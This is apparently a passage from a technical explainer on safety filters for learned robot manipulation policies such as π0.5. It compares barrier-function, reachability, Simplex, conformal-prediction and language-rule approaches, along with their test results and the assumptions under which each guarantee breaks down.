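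All four teams tested their filters on π0.5. The table shows the percentage of simulated episodes without a collision and the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

| Filter | Protected parts | Obstacles | No collision, unfiltered | No collision, filtered | Success, unfiltered | Success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | gripper | still | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| KNOWS | gripper | moving | 23.8 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
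| Agarwal | gripper, wrist, forearm | mostly moving | 34.4 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | whole arm, held object | still | 23.1 | 91.2 | 49.1 | 55.5 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the filters, because the tests use different obstacle motions and definitions of a collision. For example, Agarwal counts any disturbance that shifts the hazard by more than a millimetre as a collision. If only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, Agarwal's filter reduced collisions from 54% to 13%.

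The filter needs no retraining, and its results compare well with those of safety training. Average task success stayed about the same or rose, partly because an unfiltered robot often fails its task by knocking an obstacle onto the object it needs. AEGIS did even better when the policy controlled only the gripper's position, not its orientation, with 77.9% of episodes free of collisions.

Tracking matters a great deal when obstacles move. In Park and colleagues' tests, a filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it had collisions in 71% of episodes, compared with 76% without a filter and 27% with KNOWS. When obstacles stayed still, the same filter had collisions in 21% of episodes, compared with 27% for KNOWS.

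A filter's safety also depends on what it covers, including any object the robot is holding. Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS under their own test conditions, where 73.0% of its episodes were free of collisions, compared with 91.2% for their whole-arm filter. Their filter's rate fell to 76.7% when it no longer protected the held object. But AEGIS completed more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%. The two filters were about equal in the share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for the whole-arm filter. A developer who cares most about avoiding harm would still choose the whole-arm filter, since its failures are more often unfinished tasks than collisions.

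There is less evidence from real robots. In Agarwal's trials, a small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter 150 times a second on a full-size arm while a person repeatedly reached into its workspace. The computed margin stayed positive throughout the trial they report, in which the arm twice put a banana in a bowl. They give no collision rate for the real arm.

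### What the filter papers prove

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the vision-language model chooses the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids apart, so the objects inside them stay apart too. Before fitting the ellipsoid, however, their software discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors. Some of those points may belong to the obstacle, which makes the enclosure assumption hard to meet.

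The proof by Wilkinson and colleagues covers much more, since it applies to the whole surface of the arm and to a held object. It assumes that the map of occupied space includes every part of every obstacle, that the object stays within a known bounding volume if it shifts in the grip, and that the filter satisfies the barrier condition at every sampled point. Collisions still occurred in 9% of simulated episodes. Wilkinson and colleagues say these conditions can fail in such episodes because the sensors never detected an obstacle or the object slipped. A third cause is that the simulator's invisible contact surfaces can extend beyond the visible objects, and touching one can push the arm off its commanded speed.

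Agarwal states the standard theorem under the assumptions that the hazard is stationary, measurements are exact and control is continuous. The working system estimates the hazard's shape, issues commands 20 times a second and only approximates how the forearm will move, so Agarwal treats its reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

Park and colleagues likewise call their barrier a practical margin rather than a formal certificate. Their stated reason is that they merge two conditions for a plane separating the gripper from the obstacle. That step is harmless because whenever the merged condition holds, the plane can shift along its normal until both original conditions hold. The more serious gap is that their quadratic program replaces $h$ with a linear approximation around the current state, and they do not bound the error.

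The filters also differ in what they do when no command satisfies all the constraints, for instance because objects approach from both sides. KNOWS commands the gripper to stop, which is safe near a still obstacle but may not be near a moving one. Agarwal's system executes the policy's original command, which removes the protection when the filter cannot ensure safety. The paper lists a safe fallback as future work.

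Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, but Agarwal's experiments suggest that better perception alone would not prevent them all. Even when the filter was given the exact shape and position of stationary obstacles, collisions occurred in 14.4% of episodes with the five-ellipsoid version and 21.9% with a gripper-only version. The upper arm and elbow remained unprotected, and the other approximations in the controller probably contributed.

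### Safe but stuck

The nearest safe command may not be useful. Suppose the vase stands directly between the gripper and its target, and the policy keeps commanding 0.7 metres per second straight ahead. The filter removes only the excess speed towards the vase, so the margin follows $h(t) = 0.2\,e^{-2t}$. After two seconds the gripper is about 4 millimetres from the boundary and almost stationary, and it has not started to go around the vase. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this problem and adds a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle and back to the original path. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so a bad route can delay the robot but cannot override the constraint.

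Even when the filter steers the arm around an obstacle, it can move the arm into positions unfamiliar to the policy. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the policy on more diverse demonstrations so that it copes better with a filter's corrections.

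A filter can prevent a collision but leave the task unfinished. In Agarwal's results for still obstacles, the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with the five-ellipsoid filter. The increase is partly a sign of success, because many of these episodes would otherwise have ended in a collision. But owners may be tempted to switch the filter off if their household robot gives up on a fifth of its tasks.

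### Correcting a movement while the policy generates it

A flow-matching policy refines a whole action chunk over several passes, so software can correct the movement before the chunk is finished. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* does this with π0.5. After each of the ten passes, the method adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's next ten positions. It then checks the discrete-time barrier condition between each position and the next. If any check fails, it computes the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies all ten conditions and gives the corrected chunk to the policy for the next pass.

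Unlike filtering one command at a time, this lets the gripper begin to turn while the obstacle is still several steps away and lets the policy adapt the rest of the chunk to the correction. On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of episodes were free of collisions and 81.6% of tasks succeeded, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On tasks with several stages, the success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8%, which suggests that a correction reduces task success less when the policy can take it into account.

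The comparison is not quite fair to AEGIS. The new method took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures match those published by Hu and colleagues, whose tests required AEGIS to locate the obstacles in camera images. The paper proves no theorem about the complete method. The method protects only the gripper and assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded. Even with exact obstacle positions, 17% of episodes had a collision.

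*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* presents a similar method with more evidence from hardware. It combines all the constraints on a chunk into one smooth barrier. The method was tested in more than 150 trials on a small arm, which had to stay out of regions bounded by a plane or a sphere. The safety rate was 15% for the unmodified policy, 68% with an external filter and 100% with the barrier applied during generation. Task success rates were 75%, 68% and 77%, respectively. The result is impressive, but even if 150 trials had all used the new method and had no violations, they would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 2%.

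The project's formal claim is that the action chunk remains in the safe set "in the denoising time", meaning over the passes in which the policy refines noise into a movement. This ensures that the physical arm stays safe while executing the chunk only if the arm follows the chunk accurately and the obstacle stays at the position used to define the barrier.

### Reachability as a game against the worst case

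A control barrier function is useful only if someone can find a suitable $h$. Distance is enough for a gripper that can set its velocity directly, but for a robot with momentum, $h$ must also account for the stopping distance. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function from the robot's equations of motion.

The method treats safety as a game. The robot chooses actions to keep its smallest future margin as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make that margin as small as possible. The value function $U(x)$ is the smallest margin that occurs from state $x$ onwards if both sides play perfectly. In discrete time, the calculation starts from $U_0 = h$ and repeats

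$$U_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\, h(x),\ \max_a \min_w U_k\big(f(x,a,w)\big) \Big\}$$

where $f$ is the model of the robot, $a$ its action and $w$ the disturbance. Each round looks one step further ahead. The first term records the margin now, and the second records the best margin the robot can guarantee afterwards. The tile shield in the previous section came from the same calculation with only two possible values, safe and unsafe.

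When further rounds no longer change $U$, the states with $U(x) \ge 0$ are exactly those from which the robot can stay safe forever under every allowed disturbance. These states form the viability kernel, the largest controlled invariant set, so a filter based on them restricts the robot no more than safety requires.

In the earlier example of a robot braking before a counter, $U$ is the gap minus the stopping distance. At 1.2 metres per second with a gap of 0.35 metres, $U$ is $-0.01$, so the state lies just outside the set.

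A formula like this exists only for simple robots. For others, the usual method stores $U$ on a grid covering every combination of state variables. As *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) notes, such a grid also specifies the robot's best action and the worst disturbance in each state. But with $n$ grid points per variable and $d$ variables, it has $n^d$ points:

| System | State variables | Points at 100 per variable |
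|---|---|---|
| Robot approaching a counter (gap, speed) | 2 | 10,000 |
| Object moving in a plane (position, velocity) | 4 | 100 million |
| Object moving in space (position, velocity) | 6 | 1 trillion |
| Seven-joint arm (angles, speeds) | 14 | $10^{28}$ |

At four bytes per point, the four-variable grid needs 0.4 gigabytes and the six-variable grid needs 4 terabytes. The arm's grid would not fit on all the world's computers combined, even before adding variables for the person next to it. With only ten points per variable, the grid would still have 100 trillion points and be far too coarse to tell a near miss from a collision. *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (2022) puts the usual limit on a standard computer at four state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) surveys ways to ease the problem, such as splitting a system into smaller parts, but these depend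 on the system having a helpful structure.

Wilkinson and colleagues compute their barrier over positions in the room, so it has three dimensions however many joints the arm has. Their coarse grid has 80 points in each direction, or 512,000 in total, and a finer one covers the area where the robot is working. Because the barrier covers only positions, it does not account for momentum, and the proof has to assume that the arm can follow the commanded speeds.

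### When the value function is learned

A neural network can approximate $U$ without a grid. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* learns one controller for the robot and another for the disturbance, and estimates $U$ by simulating them against each other. Errors in the robot's controller only make the estimate cautious, because a better controller would achieve a larger margin. Errors in the disturbance's controller are more dangerous, because the estimate then leaves out worse disturbances that training missed.

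Latent safety filters do not need equations of motion. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state. A world model, which is a network trained on recordings of the robot, predicts how an action changes $z$. A classifier trained on labelled images estimates how close $z$ is to failure. Training then applies the same min-max calculation to the world model and classifier. At run time, the filter replaces the policy's action when the estimated value gets too low.

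Latent safety filters are attractive because their rules don't have to be geometric. Nobody has a formula for how close a half-open bag of rice is to spilling, but people can label pictures of spills. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims for filters that take their constraints from language. These could eventually cover hazards that distance-based barrier functions miss, such as the soft toy on the hot stove.

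What gets lost is the proof. The mathematics of the game still holds, but it now describes the world model. Several errors can make the learned filter accept an unsafe action:

- The encoder may give the same $z$ to two different situations, such as a drawer with a child's hand behind it and one without.
- The world model may predict that a tilted bag stays closed when it would really open.
- The classifier may fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of spill.
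- The network that represents $U$ may be wrong in states that its training rarely visited.
- Training usually discounts later steps to make the calculation converge, which makes a distant danger look smaller than it is.

If someone could prove that all these errors together never change $U$ by more than 3 centimetres, requiring that much margin in the filter would restore the guarantee. No such bound is available for a network that takes in camera images. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly criticise latent filters because their safety depends on how accurate the learned models are. ShieldVLA's critic has the same weakness.

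A latent filter may still prevent many accidents that a geometric filter cannot detect. The evidence for it is empirical, as it is for the learned checkers discussed earlier. The two kinds of filter can run together, but the geometric filter should override the latent one on collisions so that an error in the latent filter cannot undo the geometric filter's protection.

### Handing control to something simpler

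Another approach leaves the policy's commands unchanged until they become dangerous, then hands control to a different controller. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. Its advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify. Its simple controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe when it starts in any state within a known recovery region. A decision module chooses between the two at every control step.

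The decision module checks which states the robot could reach if the advanced controller acted for one more step. If all of them lie in the recovery region, the advanced controller keeps control. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately, while the robot can still recover. Control can return to the advanced controller once the robot is well inside the region again. The gap between the thresholds for switching away and switching back stops the system from alternating between the two controllers.

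Simplex predates VLA models, but it suits them because engineers can retrain the advanced controller without repeating the proof.

The gripper approaching the vase shows how Simplex differs from a barrier filter. Suppose the gripper is moving at 0.7 metres per second with 0.2 metres of margin, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and has a control step of 0.1 seconds. Another step at full speed uses 0.07 metres, and stopping then takes 0.1225, for a total of 0.1925. The decision module therefore allows one more step. At the next check the margin is 0.13 metres, too little for another step, so the simple controller brakes and the gripper stops with 7.5 millimetres to spare. The barrier filter with $\alpha = 2$ would have limited the speed to 0.4 metres per second at the start. Simplex interferes later, which preserves more of the policy's behaviour but leads to harder stops that could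 spill soup the robot is carrying.

The robot also needs a plan for what to do after it stops. Zhong and colleagues use a sequence of fallbacks for when none of the policy's proposals is admissible. The robot first brakes, using a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in its operating range. It then tries to back up to the last state where it had an admissible proposal. If that fails, it asks the policy for a larger and more varied set of proposals, and as a last resort it calls a person. Safety depends only on the braking, while the other steps determine how often the robot completes its task.

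### Verified stopping manoeuvres

Computing a recovery region in advance for a seven-joint arm involves the same exponential growth as the grid. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich avoids this by verifying one stopping maneuver at a time while the robot is running.

Before the arm starts a new piece of movement, software appends a stopping manoeuvre to it and calculates two sets for every moment until the arm is at rest. One contains all the space the arm could occupy, including any deviation from its planned path. The other contains all the space a person could occupy, given where the person is now and how fast people can move. The arm may start the new movement only if the sets never overlap:

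$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{arm}}(t) \cap \mathcal{R}_{\text{person}}(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } t \in [t_k,\, t_{\text{stop}}]$$

If the check fails or takes too long, the arm carries out the last stop it verified, so a safe stop is always available.

Suppose a person's hand is 0.5 metres from the arm and can move at up to 1.6 metres per second. The policy commands the arm to move towards the hand at 0.4 metres per second for 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Moving and braking take 0.3 seconds, in which the arm travels 0.08 metres and the hand could travel 0.48. The total of 0.56 metres exceeds the gap, so the filter rejects the command. At 0.2 metres per second, the arm would stop after 0.2 seconds. It would travel 0.03 metres and the hand at most 0.32, so the filter accepts the slower command.

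The calculation can run in real time on a full-size arm because it encloses only the space around a single planned movement and needs no grid over the arm's 14 state variables. However, it considers only one way of escaping. If the planned stop is not safe, the arm must stop even when it could have dodged the hand, whereas a filter based on the full value function would let it dodge. The guarantee also covers only passive safety, so the person can still walk into the arm once it has stopped.

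The method assumes that someone reaching for a cup on the far side of the table could turn towards the arm at full speed, because it does not predict what the person intends to do. As a result, the arm will often slow down for people who were never going to touch it. A learned prediction of the person's movement could reduce these slowdowns, but the proof would then depend on the prediction being right.

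Römer and colleagues apply the method to the action chunks of learned policies. Because their robot arm stops along its planned path, it can resume the policy's movement once the person moves away.

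## When does a proved safeguard fail on a real robot?

A proved safeguard fails when the robot or its surroundings violate one of the proof's assumptions. Perception often causes the failure, because a filter cannot avoid an obstacle that the sensors have not detected. Even with perfect perception, a collision filter does not limit how hard a robot presses on something it is meant to touch, and the filter enforces only the rules that someone has written as constraints.

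### Obstacles the robot misses or misplaces

Laser scanners measure distance from reflected light, so they often miss glass. The navigation tests in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) simulate a scanner that misses glass 18.8% of the time and clutter that hides 57.5% of obstacles. A barrier filter has no constraint for a glass door that the scanner missed. The filter would let the robot drive into the door at full speed and would log no violation.

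Agarwal measured how much less protection the filter gives when its position estimate is imperfect. In 624 simulated episodes, a hazard slid 30 centimetres while the robot worked. The policy alone collided in 46% of episodes. With the filter on, the rate was 30% when the hazard's estimated position stayed fixed from the start, 22% when software tracked it by camera, and 18% when the filter received its exact shape and position. In six episodes, the vision-language model described the wrong object and the filter guarded that one instead, an error that can't be seen in the average collision rate.

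Detecting the hazard again at regular intervals did not improve the rate, which stayed at 30%. To avoid jumping to the wrong object, the software rejected any new position more than 5 centimetres from the last accepted one, so it also rejected the correct position of a hazard that had moved further than that.

The simplest remedy for hidden obstacles is to treat space the robot cannot see as occupied. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to react and brake, including a 0.2-metre margin, but its view is blocked and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The robot should slow down even if its map shows an empty aisle. By the same stopping-distance formula, about 1.04 metres per second would be slow enough. In a cluttered kitchen, where a robot can rarely see far, this rule would keep it slow most of the time.

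### A margin for measurement error

If the robot has detected an obstacle but misjudged its position, a larger margin can restore the proof. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimated state $\hat x$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the true one. Their filter accepts a command $u$ only if

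$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \varepsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(\hat x)$$

Without the middle term, this is the ordinary barrier condition. The constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ bound how quickly the other terms change with the state, and therefore how much an error of $\varepsilon$ could distort them. $L_2$ multiplies the size of the command because the same position error matters more when the robot moves fast.

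In the earlier example of a gripper approaching a vase, $\alpha$ was 2 per second and a margin of 0.2 metres allowed a speed of 0.4 metres per second. For this gripper $L_1 = \alpha$ and $L_2 = 0$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha(\hat h - \varepsilon)$, where $\hat h$ is the measured margin. If the measurement could be wrong by $\varepsilon = 5$ centimetres, the limit falls to 0.3 metres per second, which is the right limit for the worst case, a true margin of 0.15 metres.

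The proof also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. Camera images often violate this assumption, because a cupboard door looks the same whether or not a child is crouching behind it. No value of $\varepsilon$ fixes this, since the child is missing from the estimate.

The bound $\varepsilon$ must also hold everywhere in the safe set, while machine learning usually measures average error. Dean and colleagues therefore use a simplified model in which the error depends on how much training data lies nearby:

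$$\|\hat x - x\| \le L\gamma + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N_\gamma(x)}}$$

$N_\gamma(x)$ is the number of training examples within distance $\gamma$ of the state, and $L$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the learning method. Suppose $L\gamma$ is 1 centimetre and $\sigma$ is 10. With 100 nearby examples the error is at most 2 centimetres, with four it is at most 6, and with none there is no bound. The robot therefore needs dense training data throughout the safe set, especially where the barrier condition tolerates little error. Collecting that much data is feasible when the state consists of a few positions and angles, but not when it covers every possible arrangement of a kitchen.

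Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway that estimated its tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 pictures. The Segway left its safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so strictly speaking the proof did not cover that moment.

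### Estimating the margin from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such a margin without a model of the sensor. An engineer compares the robot's estimates with the true positions in $n$ calibration cases and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the margin $q$ is the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ in that list. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies the method to a robot that balances on a ball, states the guarantee:

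$$P(\text{new error} \le q) \ge 1-\delta$$

With 99 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. This holds for any distribution of errors. If the margin is 4 centimetres, using it as $\varepsilon$ for the gripper gives a speed limit of 0.32 metres per second.

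A 95% bound is weak protection for a robot that measures ten times a second, because the error would exceed the margin about once every two seconds. Stricter bounds need more data, since the method works only if the number of calibration cases, $n$, is at least $1/\delta - 1$, where $\delta$ is the allowed error rate. An engineer would need about 288,000 calibration cases to limit the expected number of such errors to one in an eight-hour day of 288,000 measurements. Consecutive video frames would not count as separate cases because they show nearly the same scene.

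Planning ahead also increases the amount of data required. *Safe-Ballbot* predicts where obstacles will be at several future moments, and each prediction could be wrong. For 20 predictions to all hold with 95% probability, each must hold with 99.75% probability, which takes at least 399 recorded obstacle movements.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to occur in any order. A margin calibrated in bright laboratory kitchens therefore does not carry over to a dim kitchen.

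Even in familiar kitchens, the 95% is an average over situations. Suppose a person's hand is clearly visible in 96% of a robot's measurements, with errors below 4 centimetres, and half hidden in the other 4%, with errors of 15 centimetres. A 4-centimetre margin meets the 95% target but fails every time the hand is half hidden. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error bound vary with the system's state, because perception error often does. This fixes the problem only if the calibration data contains enough measurements of half-hidden hands.

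The guarantee does not cover objects the robot fails to detect. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges the ellipsoid around each obstacle until it contains the whole obstacle with a chosen probability, but the robot can only draw an ellipsoid around an obstacle it has detected. If a missed object counts as an infinite error and a scanner misses 18.8% of glass, no finite margin can cover glass with 95% probability.

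### Learned models in unfamiliar situations

The world model inside a latent safety filter can make badly wrong predictions in situations absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered one of its forbidden zones. When a sequence of actions led into that zone, the model predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would approve the actions.

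The UNISafe filter adds a group of networks that all predict the next state. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. UNISafe treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure to avoid, just like a collision. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

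In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows how 1,000 runs ended.

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with a measure that also counts random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

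UNISafe, a filter that works from camera images, halved the failure rate and made the robot more successful. Seo and colleagues also tested it on a real arm playing Jenga, replaying 50 action sequences that had previously brought the tower down. It prevented more collapses than the ordinary latent filter.

Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold, but its guarantee covers only false alarms. It ensures that, with high probability, UNISafe flags few steps of a run that resembles the training data. It does not limit how many dangerous, unfamiliar steps go unflagged, because calibrating for those would require examples of situations nobody has recorded. In a test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%. Seo and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee zero failures and assumes there are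 no unknown disturbances or visual distractions.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low there, and the car hit an obstacle even though UNISafe was switched on. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. When the two differ, their filter widens the range of possible states and bases its action on the most dangerous one. It steered the car away in time in the slippery zone and also reduced failures in hardware tests.

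The width of that range adapts as the robot runs. It grows after an error that exceeds it and shrinks otherwise. Over $T$ steps, the share of errors that exceed the range differs from the target $\delta$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\delta,\, 1-\delta) + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the range adapts. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps, this is 0.02, so errors exceed the range in at most 70 steps. Remarkably, the result makes no assumption about the scene. But Cao and Bansal also cap the range, because distant latent states may not correspond to anything physical, and with the cap the guarantee again requires a run that resembles the calibration runs. The theorem counts prediction errors, not collisions, and all 70 could occur in a row just before a crash. An obstacle that the camera never shows produces no error at all.

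### Tasks that require contact

A filter that forbids all contact would prevent a robot from picking up a cup, so collision filters exempt some objects. KNOWS, the filter by Park and colleagues, exempts the object the policy is reaching for, and Agarwal's filter covers only objects the robot has no reason to touch. Once an object is exempt, the barrier condition no longer limits how hard the gripper pushes it. Kim and colleagues' survey lists weak formal support for contact-rich tasks among the field's persistent gaps.

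Safe contact needs limits on force and energy instead of distance. Many controllers make the arm respond to contact as if it were a mass attached to a damped spring:

$$M\dot v + Dv + Kx = F$$

$F$ is the measured contact force, $x$ is the arm's displacement from its reference position and $v$ is the speed of that displacement. Software sets the virtual mass $M$, damping $D$ and stiffness $K$. If a robot misjudges the position of a socket by 1 centimetre, an arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre presses on the socket with 20 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 2 newtons.

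In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), a network built on OpenVLA chooses the target object and proposes these three settings. A separate shield adjusts the proposals 250 times a second to keep the controller passive. A passive controller never gives out more energy than it has stored or received through contact, so it cannot keep adding energy to a vibration until something breaks.

Changing the settings during contact can violate passivity. Raising the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 while the arm is displaced by 2 centimetres adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1800 \times 0.02^2 = 0.36$ joules to the virtual spring. The shield covers such changes from a tracked energy reserve, called an energy tank. Damping adds energy to the tank, and increases in stiffness or mass remove 1.2 times the energy they require, so this change needs 0.43 joules. If the tank holds only 0.3 joules above its minimum, the shield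 applies 69% of the change, and the stiffness rises to about 1,450.

The paper proves that this energy limit holds whatever the network proposes, as long as the arm's displacement and speed stay within assumed bounds and the simulated spring obeys the energy balance. In a test with 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, none of the shielded settings broke the passivity condition, compared with 50.5% of settings without that part of the shield.

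Cao and colleagues point out that passivity does not limit peak force. A falling hammer, for example, is passive. PaCo-VLA therefore has a separate force monitor, which slows the arm to 40% of its speed when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops it at 25 newtons. But the monitor can respond only to force it has already measured, and in the kind of impact it is set to detect, force rises by 6,000 newtons per second, or 24 newtons between checks.

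In 192 simulated attempts to plug in a connector, PaCo-VLA had no passivity violations, but 4.7% of attempts exceeded the force or torque limits. In a different set of 144 trials, with random proposals passing through the same shield, 20.8% were unsafe. The proved limit on energy therefore holds whatever the policy proposes, but force still depends on the proposals.

Real-robot results are better. PaCo-VLA inserted the connector in 27 of 30 attempts. None of the 90 trials, which included two other controllers, exceeded a force threshold, though that result is compatible with a violation rate of up to 3.3%. The thresholds also suit connectors rather than people, since pressing a knife against someone's hand with 15 newtons could cause a serious injury.

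### From a sentence to a constraint

Carrying a cup of water over a laptop is dangerous even if nothing touches the laptop. A distance-based filter would allow it, because the space above the laptop is empty. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find rules against such hazards and a barrier filter to enforce them.

The software first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene and labels each object. It then sends GPT-4o the name of the held object and asks about the other objects one at a time. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o returns that the robot must not move the cup above the laptop, should take extra care near it and should keep the cup upright. The software extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the robot's reach, fits a smooth surface around it and gives the filter a barrier function for that region.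 When extra care is needed, the software makes the filter slow the gripper sooner. If the robot is holding a dry sponge, it can still move the sponge above the laptop.

The table shows how often the arm broke any constraint while people steered it by remote control, as a percentage of time steps.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | With language rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
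| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

These zeros cover only the constraints the language model generated, so breaking a rule it omitted would not count as a violation. On a test set of more than 50 correct rules, the model found 99% when asked about one object at a time and 78% when asked for all the rules at once. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so performance in new homes may be lower.

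Only 60% of the rules the language model generated were correct. An unnecessary rule is usually safer than a missing one, but it closes off space the robot may need. Errors can also start before the language model, in the mapping software. It picks each label from a fixed list of 200 categories, so an object that is not on the list gets the closest label.

Brunke and colleagues put the rule about keeping the cup upright in the filter's objective as a penalty, because a hard constraint could leave the filter with no solution. Like the penalties in preference training, this makes tilting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

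*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, published in August 2026, describes a filter that does not use explicit geometry. One network takes in the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box", and estimates whether an action will break that rule. In a simulated pick-and-place task, a controller that ignored the rules had collisions in 76% of runs. Adding the filter cut this to 46%, but also cut task success from 100% to 40%. A version that received the exact positions of all objects also had collisions in 46% of runs, so perception was not the only problem.

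The filter did worse with unfamiliar objects. In tests where the controller headed straight for the forbidden object, unfamiliar objects raised the collision rate from 26% to 52% in the pick-and-place task and from 38% to 56% in a table-wiping task. In a task that involved picking up coloured blocks in a given order, new colours made no difference with three blocks but reduced the share of correct runs from 64% to 44% with four. The filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the rule, according to the paper.

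Such a filter also needs labelled examples of broken rules, and vision-language models cannot yet supply them reliably. The same team tested eleven models on 250 scenes in which the robot had broken a rule and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe scenes. Two models labelled every scene safe. The test did not include the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2.

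For now, explicit rules have a practical advantage over a learned judgement, because a person can read the list before the robot starts and add a missing rule, such as the one about the laptop. The proof covers only the listed rules, so the person remains responsible for any that are missing.

### No safe command, or no progress

Constraints that are easy to satisfy separately can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a hand approaches the gripper from each side at 0.2 metres per second, with a margin of 5 centimetres to each. With $\alpha = 2$, the left hand's constraint requires the gripper to move right at 0.1 metres per second or more. The right hand's constraint requires it to move left at least that fast, so the filter has no solution.

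Allowing for measurement error makes conflicts between constraints more common. Suppose both hands are still, with measured margins of 4 centimetres and a possible error of 5. The filter must allow for the possibility that the gripper is already too close to each hand. The constraint for the hand on the left then requires the gripper to move right, and the constraint for the hand on the right requires it to move left, so even standing still fails the check. Each unnecessary rule from a language model adds another constraint that can conflict with the rest.

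Dean and colleagues handle infeasibility by letting the filter violate the constraint at a high penalty. The robot then always gets a command, but they acknowledge that the command may not be safe. A verified fallback is sounder, but here the filter would have to anticipate the second hand while the robot still has room to retreat.

A filter can also reduce harm by stopping the robot from doing almost all useful work. In the table-wiping task, the language-conditioned filter reduced the collision rate only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to 6%.

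As the AEGIS tests showed, corrections can also move the arm into positions unfamiliar to the policy. The policy's next proposals are then less reliable, according to *Intervention-Robust VLA*, so the filter may have to correct those too. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all commands. The policy generates ten commands at a time and receives no information about corrections until the next batch, so it cannot replan within a batch. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrected actions back to the policy.

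If every assumption of the proof holds, this drift harms task performance but not safety. But an unusual arm position may block the camera's view or put an object where the detector performs poorly. A correction that was safe on its own can then increase the error in the measurements that the next correction depends on.

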